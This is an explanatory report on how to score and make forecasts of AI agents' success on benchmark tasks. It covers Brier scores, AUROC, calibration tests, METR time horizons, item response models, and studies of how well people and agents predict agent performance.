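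AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination alone. The evaluator picks a threshold and counts every task with a predicted probability above it as a predicted success. The hit rate is the share of solved tasks above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of unsolved tasks above it. At a threshold of 50%, the example has a hit rate of 5/7 and a false alarm rate of 1/3. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low.

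The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one. The agent solved seven tasks and failed three, which makes 21 pairs of one solved and one unsolved task. The solved task had the higher forecast in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every solved task had a higher forecast than every unsolved one.

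AUROC does not measure calibration. If the forecaster had halved every probability, the order of the tasks and the AUROC of 0.81 would have stayed the same, but the Brier score would have risen to 0.349. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore advise against using AUROC as an overall measure of forecasts. AUROC is suited to narrower questions, such as which tasks a reviewer should examine first.

### How little ten tasks prove

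A forecaster whose probabilities are all exactly right will still have a Brier score above zero, because an agent will sometimes fail a task it has a 70% chance of completing. The expected score for a task with success probability x is x(1 − x), which averages 0.1345 over the example's ten probabilities. The actual score was 0.2055. The difference may be due to chance or to errors in the probabilities.

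The statistician David Spiegelhalter devised a test for this. It divides the excess by the standard deviation that the total would have if the forecasts were right and the results independent:

z = [sum of (x − y)² − sum of x(1 − x)] / √[sum of (1 − 2x)²x(1 − x)].

For the example, z = (2.055 − 1.345) / 0.665 = 1.07. The score is about one standard deviation worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect. Under the normal approximation, which is rough for so few tasks, such a forecaster would score this badly or worse about one time in seven. The results are therefore consistent with either poor calibration or good calibration and mild bad luck. If the same pattern of errors continued, z would reach 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance, at about 34 tasks.

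The test can detect larger errors with fewer forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applies it to several statistical methods for predicting whether a repeated experiment will find a significant effect. For the weakest method, z was 2.5 on 18 economics experiments and 10.0 on 73 psychology experiments. A set of forecasts can also pass the test without being informative. The best method passed in economics with a z of 0.8, but its Brier score there was less than 5% better than that of a constant forecast equal to the share of replications that succeeded.

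The test can also miss that a forecaster was too pessimistic about both easy and hard tasks. A success raises z if the forecast was below 50% and lowers it if the forecast was above 50%, so the two effects can cancel. To check for such a bias, the evaluator can compare the forecast and actual totals. In the example, they differ by 1.3 standard deviations if the results are independent, which is also unremarkable.

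Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, and for agents they seldom are. A failing tool can affect many tasks at once, and so can a single misjudgement by the forecaster. If the forecaster underestimates how well a new model handles web servers, the forecasts for all the web tasks will be too low, and five surprises may have one cause. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the same warning about their bands, which assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable.

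A little dependence matters a great deal on a large benchmark. If n tasks each have a success probability p and every pair of results has a correlation c, the variance of the total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c].

If an agent has a 0.5 probability of solving each of 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score is 2.2 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.05 between task outcomes, it is 11.4 points. This is much more than the spread Bjarnason and colleagues saw across repeated runs of a fixed set-up, because a forecaster is also unsure how good the agent is, and that uncertainty affects every task.

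The effect on the Brier score depends on the mix of forecasts. If an agent is better than expected on every task, the scores for tasks A to F tend to improve while those for G to J get worse, so part of the effect cancels. On a hard benchmark where nearly all the forecasts are low, almost none of it cancels, and Spiegelhalter's standard deviation is too small. An evaluator can guard against false confidence by grouping tasks that depend on the same skill or tool and checking whether the conclusion holds when any one group is left out. Forecasts for several different agents and benchmarks provide even better evidence.

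### Scoring a forecast of the total

When the forecast is a single number for the whole benchmark, the simplest measure is the absolute error. In the example, the forecast total of 5.5 missed the actual total by 1.5 tasks, or 15 percentage points. The average error over many benchmarks shows the typical size of a miss, but not whether the forecaster knew how uncertain each forecast was.

To show whether they are calibrated, forecasters have to state a range for each result. Coverage is the share of those ranges that contain the result, and for 90% ranges it should be about 90%. Measuring it well takes many ranges, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss with three or more out of ten 90% ranges about 7% of the time. Coverage is also easy to manipulate. Someone who knows nothing could reach 90% by giving a range of 0 to 100% for nine benchmarks and a very narrow range for the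 tenth.

Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that also accounts for width, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance between the range and any result outside it. If an agent scores 63%, a range of 30% to 70% gets a score of 40. A range of 40% to 60% gets a score of 20 + 20 × 3 = 80, so the narrower range was the worse forecast.

A forecaster can also give a probability for every possible total. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole set of probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and describes it as strictly proper. For a count of solved tasks, the evaluator starts with the forecast probability that the total would be k or less, for each number k, and subtracts 1 if the total was k or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the sum of the squared differences,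 which is the same as adding up the Brier scores for the yes-or-no question at each k.

If the ten results are independent, the example's probabilities imply a 19% chance of at most four successes, 49% of at most five, 81% of at most six and 96.5% of at most seven. The agent solved seven, so a perfect forecast would have given 0% for the first three and 100% for the last. The squared differences from a perfect forecast, summed over all possible totals, give a CRPS of 0.94 tasks. The unit is tasks because the CRPS of a single number predicted with certainty is its absolute error. Predicting six with certainty would have scored 1, and giving every total from 0 to 10 the same probability would have scored 1.27.

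Evaluators can combine this score with the Brier score when a set includes both yes-or-no and numeric questions. Epoch AI reports a pooled figure for BTF-3 that combines the two scores across 1,515 yes-or-no questions and 392 numeric ones.

### Scoring against repeated attempts

If an agent makes several attempts at a task, the evaluator can compare the forecast with its pass rate. Suppose the forecast was x and the agent's pass rate over n attempts was q. Scoring every attempt separately and averaging gives

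average Brier score = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so leaving it out and scoring only the squared distance from the pass rate will not change who did better. But it will make the scores much smaller, so a report should state which version it uses. Each task should count once, however many attempts the agent made at it, because twenty attempts at one task provide a lot of evidence about the agent's chance on that task but very little about how well the forecaster predicts others.

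The pass rate q from n attempts is only an estimate of the true success probability p, so the expected squared distance between it and the forecast x is (x − p)² + p(1 − p)/n. If an agent solves a task in three of six attempts and the forecast was 30%, the squared distance is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The evaluator can estimate the part due to chance as q(1 − q)/(n − 1), which is 0.25/5 = 0.05. Chance alone would account for a gap of this size, so the six attempts are no evidence that the forecast was wrong. Subtracting this estimate on every task and averaging the results gives a fairer measure of the forecaster's error, although individual tasks can come out negative.

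The noise is largest with a single attempt per task. A forecaster who knew every task's success probability p exactly would still expect an average Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p). The repeated attempts by Li and colleagues suggest how much this unavoidable error varies between agents. If the observed pass rates are close to the true probabilities, it is at most about 0.06 for GPT-6 Astra but could be as high as 0.20 for Kimi-K3, which had mixed results on most tasks.

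A forecaster who scored 0.15 would therefore have done poorly on the first agent and perhaps very well on the second. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* warns against comparing Brier scores across different datasets for this reason, and against taking a low score as proof of calibration. If an agent has a 5% chance at each task in a benchmark, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.0475. Someone who calls every task impossible has an expected score of 0.05, which is nearly as good, even though an attacker who kept trying one of those tasks would probably succeed eventually.

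## Predicting single tasks from difficulty and past results

An evaluator can use the results of earlier attempts to calculate a forecast for a new task. The calculation requires measures of the task's difficulty and the agent's ability. METR's method measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. Item response models, which come from educational testing, infer difficulty from which agents solved the task. A recent extension of these models estimates difficulty from the task's text and files, before any agent has tried it.

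### From human working time to a probability

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The method has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the agents. A task typically gets about four human attempts.
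2. Combine the successful times into a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 and the ordinary mean is 70.
3. Where too few people succeed or nobody can be timed, use an expert's value instead. METR did this for 29% of the tasks.
4. Run the agent several times on every task and record the successes.
5. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any human time.

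The curve is a logistic one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the success probability, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to one agent's results. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. The fitted a and b are the ones with the best logarithmic score on the agent's results. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in that score, so sixteen variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

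The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the human time at which the log-odds are 0. Writing the formula with h gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b log₂(h / t).

Suppose an agent has a horizon h of 120 minutes and a slope b of 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A new task would take a skilled person t = 45 minutes. The ratio h/t is 2.67, its base-2 logarithm is 1.415, and the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 1.415 = 0.849. The forecast probability of success is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−0.849)), or 70%.

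| Human time | Forecast probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of only 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve's forecasts are therefore least trustworthy near 0 or 100%.

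The curve also cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, because it has only two adjustable parameters. METR (2026) noted that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it rarely solves. The new successes flatten the whole curve, which lowers the forecasts for short tasks even though the agent is no worse at them.

### What human time leaves out

The curve gives the same forecast to every task of the same length. For GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older suite, that forecast is about 50% for tasks near two hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks and always failed another third. Forecasting 50% for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who knew the true probability for each task would expect a score of 0.083 at most, because only the third that GPT-5 sometimes solved would be uncertain.

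*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's public data from October 2026, found the same pattern across the suite. If the fitted curves gave the right probability for every task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI system on one task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Much of the variation that looks random to someone who knows only how long a task takes humans therefore comes from stable properties of the task and the agent.

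Human time predicts difficulty much better over the whole range, from tasks of seconds to tasks of many hours. Nguyen and Fithian call it a strong predictor on METR's suite, judged against a reference line on which it would explain half of the variation in difficulty. This implies that it explains roughly half or more. They also point to two studies in which it predicted little, one of video-understanding tasks and one of a broad range of work tasks. An evaluator who applies the method to a new field should first check that longer tasks there are harder for agents.

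Even within one field, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents complete its research tasks unaided. In October the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, a drop of 0.46 in log-odds for a doubling of human time. The gap between kinds of work was far wider. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users.

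METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster should therefore estimate h from tasks of the same kind as the new one, even if there are fewer of them.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from the measurements. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* lists several possible causes, including noise in the human completion times and tasks that rely on websites that may have changed since people were timed. It adds that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a logistic curve.

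### Item response models

If several agents have already tried a task, their results give a more direct measure of its difficulty. An item response model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty d. In its simplest form, which statisticians call the Rasch model,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 1, a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2, and a 73% chance if it is 0. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Only the difference between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty affects the forecast, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the forecasts unchanged.

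METR's curve has the same structure, with a as the ability and b log₂ t as the difficulty. It can predict success on a task before any agent has attempted it, but it assigns the same difficulty to every two-hour task. The Rasch model can show that one two-hour task is much harder than another, but only after agents have attempted both.

The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of web and cryptography tasks. One agent solves 80% of the web tasks and 40% of the cryptography tasks, and a second agent does the reverse. The model gives the two agents equal abilities and the two kinds of task equal average difficulties, so it forecasts that each agent will solve 60% of each kind, which is wrong by 20 points in every case. More elaborate versions give each agent several abilities, but estimating these requires more results.

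### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first model replaces log₂ t in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend to fit the results. The curve cannot fall as human time rises, and it is the same for all the AI systems. Their second is an item response model in which a task's difficulty is the value of such a curve plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself.

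The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks of different lengths were about equally hard for the AI systems. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The straight line can also give badly wrong predictions for single tasks in this range. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts that an agent that solves half of the 3-minute tasks will solve only 14% of the 24-minute ones, whereas a nearly flat curve predicts about the same success on both.

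There were earlier signs of this. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who had written tasks for one of METR's suites. In the discussion under it, a commenter looked only at the tasks that METR had never made public. Among those shorter than an hour, the commenter could hardly tell whether longer tasks were harder.

To compare forecasts, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. This imitates forecasting an unfamiliar kind of task fairly well, because the models were not fitted to any closely related tasks. It doesn't test forecasts for unfamiliar agents, since every fit included results from all 26 agents. Both new models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 combinations of four scores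 and three ways of weighting the tasks.

Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest ones, the three fitted curves nearly coincide, so a forecaster predicting a current agent's success on tasks of several hours would get almost the same probability from either method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar result with another item response model, four versions of which fitted METR's data equally well and differed only in their forecasts.

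The second model also helps with tasks that no one has tried yet. Their random amounts are unknown, so the forecaster has to average over them. Suppose tasks of a certain length are equally likely to be easy for an agent, with log-odds of 3, or hard, with log-odds of −1. The probabilities of success are 95% and 27%, so the right forecast for a new task is their average, 61%. Putting the average log-odds of 1 into the formula would give 73%. A forecaster who treats an estimated difficulty as exact will make this error repeatedly and be overconfident.

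### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each human time as exact, though many rest on a few attempts or on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November blog post with published code, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

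Leaving out failed human attempts is one source of such error. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also expects an error in the other direction, because its contractors start out knowing less about the task than a professional doing the same work in an ordinary job, and so take longer. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the rest.

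With a slope of 0.6, an error of 2.3 times in the horizon would turn a 50% forecast into 33% or 67%. But the forecast depends only on the ratio of h to t. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, the horizon doubles too, and the forecast for a new task timed in the same way doesn't change. The forecast can be wrong when the new task is timed differently from METR's tasks. An engineer might say that a repair in a familiar project takes 30 minutes when one of METR's contractors would need 90. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the forecast chance of success is 77% using the engineer's time and 56% using the contractor's.

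*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeated METR's original analysis without the tasks whose times were estimated and found almost the same trend. One explanation it offers is that most of these tasks were so hard that no AI system ever solved them, so errors in their times had little effect. Those errors start to matter once agents begin to solve such tasks.

### Few long tasks, and tasks that need judgement

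The January 2026 version of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. This is now the range that matters for the best agents. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it solves. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance of success on a 24-hour task is 35% at the central estimate, 20% at the low end of the interval and 71% at the high end. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its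 current task suite.

As agents solve more of the suite, choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For a task as long as the original horizon, a 20% reduction lowers the predicted chance of success only from 50% to 45%, if the slope stays the same. The choice of tasks can have a larger effect. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. Its predicted chance of success on a four-hour task would have risen from 38% to 48%, though the model had not changed.

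When the set of tasks is small, developers can also raise an agent's time horizon without making it better at other work. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the data behind the 2025 horizons, and their topics were public. Training on those topics, even by accident, would make forecasts for unrelated tasks too high.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes appendices on estimating difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian had asked for diagnostic plots whenever a suite was extended to longer tasks, because the relation between human time and difficulty may not stay straight beyond one day.

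The revision adds far longer tasks and others that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

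This is probably because developers train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics. No program can check the choice of a research direction. A forecaster who applies a horizon measured on programming tasks to such work will probably be too optimistic, even with a perfect estimate of how long the work takes a human. As a simple precaution, forecasters can record whether a program or a person will judge each task's result, and fit the two groups separately.

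### Predicting tasks that no agent has tried

New benchmarks often lack both human completion times and past results. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from the task's own materials. It uses public results from four programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Pro, a harder, related benchmark with more varied projects; Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has command-line tasks; and GSO, in which the agent has to make a program run faster.

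The method first fits a Rasch model to the results, which gives every old task a difficulty. It then turns each task into numbers in two ways. One is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The other is a set of ratings that a language model gives the task on 15 features, such as how easily someone could verify a solution and how much specialist knowledge it requires. A linear formula, fitted to the old tasks, converts these numbers into a difficulty. For a new task, the formula gives the difficulty d, and the agent's earlier results give its ability θ.

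Agents get a similar treatment. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but their parts often do, so Ge and colleagues split ability into two terms:

θ = ability of the model + ability of the scaffold.

If a model has an ability of 1.2 and a scaffold has an ability of 0.3, the pair has a 62% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1.0, even if nobody has run them together. Adding the two abilities assumes that a good scaffold raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Ge and colleagues found that this is nearly as accurate as estimating a separate ability for each pair, but they warn that the assumption may stop holding as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

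The researchers tested the method by hiding some results and predicting them. The table gives AUROC, which measures only how well the predictions rank successes above failures. For hidden tasks and benchmarks, the scores are for the version of the method that uses the 15 ratings. The upper limit comes from a model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones, so no real forecaster could use it.

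| What was hidden | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Ge and colleagues' method | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Some pairs of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
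| Some pairs of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For hidden tasks, the baseline uses each agent's average pass rate on the other tasks as its prediction. This does not distinguish between tasks, so the baseline's 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified comes entirely from separating strong agents from weak ones. On a single agent, it would score 0.5. The table therefore does not show how well the method ranks tasks for a single agent, which is what a forecaster with a table like A to J needs.

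For hidden pairs, the baseline is the share of other agents that solved each task. It scored 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the elaborate method scored on tasks without results. The comparison is rough because the hidden results differ between the two tests, but the baseline's lead is wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If other agents have already attempted a task, their results probably predict another agent's success better than any description of the task does.

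Task descriptions help prediction more when they include the solution. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement scored 0.786, and adding the project's code, the tests and the reference solution raised the score to 0.845. On GSO, leaving out only the solution lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.728. Benchmark authors have these materials, but a company deciding whether to give an agent a new problem usually has no solution to show the rater.

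When a whole benchmark was hidden, accuracy fell well below the upper limit, and Ge and colleagues describe such forecasts as a coarse first estimate. AUROC may overstate their quality, because it would not show that the new benchmark was much harder than the formula predicted and that every probability was too high. An evaluator who needs probabilities rather than a ranking should run a few of the new tasks and compare the average result with the average forecast before relying on the remaining forecasts.

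In another of the paper's experiments, the predicted ability of 30 hidden pairs of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified was off by 0.79 on average before the agent had attempted any tasks. An error of that size turns a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 69% or 31%, and it shifts the agent's forecasts for all tasks in the same direction. Results from about ten randomly chosen tasks were enough to estimate ability equally well without the prediction.

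The method can't forecast results for a new model or scaffold, because it estimates their abilities from past results. Ge and colleagues left such agents out of their tests, along with agents that combine several models or do not disclose which one they use. METR's curve has the same limitation, because a and b are estimated from the agent's own runs. A forecaster can start from the estimated ability of the previous model in the same family and add something for progress, but must judge how much to add.

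## Predicting single tasks by judgement, by people and by the agents themselves

Most people who give a task to an agent have no fitted curve to predict whether it will succeed, so they guess from reading the task and recalling what similar models have done. An agent can also estimate its own probability of success if asked before the run. Both kinds of guess provide some information about which tasks the agent will solve, but the probabilities are often badly wrong.

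### What people expect of a model

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public game in which players read questions, such as what the capital of France is, and enter the probability that GPT-4 answers each one correctly. The game scores players by their average logarithmic score (log-loss). It covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

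At the end, players on Carlini's site learn how well calibrated they were. One player was rated "highly over-confident" and advised that being less confident would have improved their score, even with no more correct answers. For example, if a player gives GPT-4 a 99% chance on each of ten questions and it gets nine right, the average log-loss is 0.47, compared with 0.33 if the player had said 90% each time. Players can compare their calibration with everyone else's in a histogram, but Carlini does not appear to have published a summary of all the results.

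People often judge a model from a few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

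For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the responses. Based on the same model, a success on an easy question seems to do little for people's confidence in a hard one, while a failure on the easy question seems to lower it.

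This way of reasoning works if anyone who can do the hard question can also do the easy one, which is often false for language models. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked footballers as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

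A more capable model can therefore cause more trouble when mistakes are serious. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right seems to be above 50%, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. For a user who demands 99%, it came last with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. That gap is small, and the expectations came from the fitted model rather than directly from people, so the result points to a possible risk but is weak evidence of its size.

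*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people mispredict AI performance because they judge questions by how hard they are for humans. Participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics questions for which human difficulty had no correlation with ChatGPT's success. They still relied heavily on human difficulty, even after observing many results. The design, which Raux (2023) registered as *Human learning about AI performance*, gave them a reason to take care by paying them both for solving questions and for predicting performance. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, fewer participants relied on it inappropriately.

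Human working time, one measure of how hard a task is for people, predicts agents' success fairly well across METR's suite, though it predicted little in two other fields. A forecaster who feels that a task is hard should check whether their sense of difficulty has predicted agents' results on similar tasks.

People also tend to assume that an AI system's abilities are correlated. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they do so even after seeing evidence against it. The Rasch model rests on the same assumption.

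Forecasters can avoid generalising carelessly from one result by deciding in advance how much it should count. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 240 people estimated what they would believe about an AI system after one correct or one incorrect answer, then reported what they actually believed as the answers came in. An evaluation team could likewise write down, before a run, how much a surprise on one web task should change its forecasts for the others.

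### What agents expect of themselves

Before agents were common, researchers studied language models' predictions about themselves. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic trained models to estimate whether they would know the answer to a question. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave higher probabilities to the problems they solved than to those they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except that Claude models improved with general capability. Models' difficulty ratings seem no more useful. The Decoder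 describes a study in which such ratings predicted the models' own errors barely better than chance, even for GPT-5.

Agents have more to predict, since success depends on many steps of reading, editing and testing. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro at several points:

- Before the attempt, an agent could read the task, the project's files and its history, but could not change or run anything.
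- During the attempt, an agent judged the record of the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the attempt, an agent reviewed the finished code change. A second version of the instructions told it to search for bugs before giving a probability.

The estimating agent always used the same model as the agent doing the work. The table compares the average estimates with the actual success rates and gives the AUROC and Brier score for each set of estimates.

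| Model and actual success rate | Time of estimate | Average overestimate, in points | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | 39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After a bug search | 26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After a bug search | 40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
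| | After | 34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After a bug search | 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

In the most quoted result, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77% when reviewing finished work. Before the attempt, its average estimate was 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. All nine Brier scores in the table are worse than 0.25, the score for predicting 50% every time.

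For all three models, estimates made before the attempt had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.09 higher than ordinary reviews of the finished work. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Still, it is surprising that reading the finished code gave the reviewer no clear advantage.

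Confidence usually fell during the attempt. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that the confidence of Claude Sonnet models rose as they worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They asked the working agent after every tool call, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate agent. This may explain the difference, although the tasks and models differed too. Anyone who wants to stop an agent when its confidence drops should first test whether the drop predicts failure in their own set-up.

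Asking several agents does not reliably solve the problem either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models forecast the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Averaging cancels errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but three agents that are all too optimistic make few errors in opposite directions.

### A plausible plan and a working result

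One of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. GPT-style estimates made before an attempt would normally be high, but here the agent gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was that the code had to use an exact internal name from the browser engine, which the agent had no way to look up. After seeing the finished code, a reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed.

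The reviewer had in effect judged whether the code looked like a solution. A task for the Open Library website shows the same error and one way to reduce it. The fix had to make a new identifier appear in search results, and it also failed. An ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line addition that matched the code around it and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

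Across the 100 tasks, searching for bugs cut the average overestimate by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review, and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount on tasks it solved and tasks it failed, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, as they should in a useful review, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. A forecaster could also ask an agent to list likely causes of failure before a run, but Kaddour and colleagues tested the bug search only on finished work.

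### Similar confidence on easy and hard benchmarks

Agents are not always overconfident. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of repair problems, for a total of 558 forecasts. The table gives Brier skill relative to a constant forecast at the observed pass rate.

| Model | Average forecast | Pass rate | Brier skill | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
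|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 0.060 | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 0.018 | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 2,909 | 25,036 |
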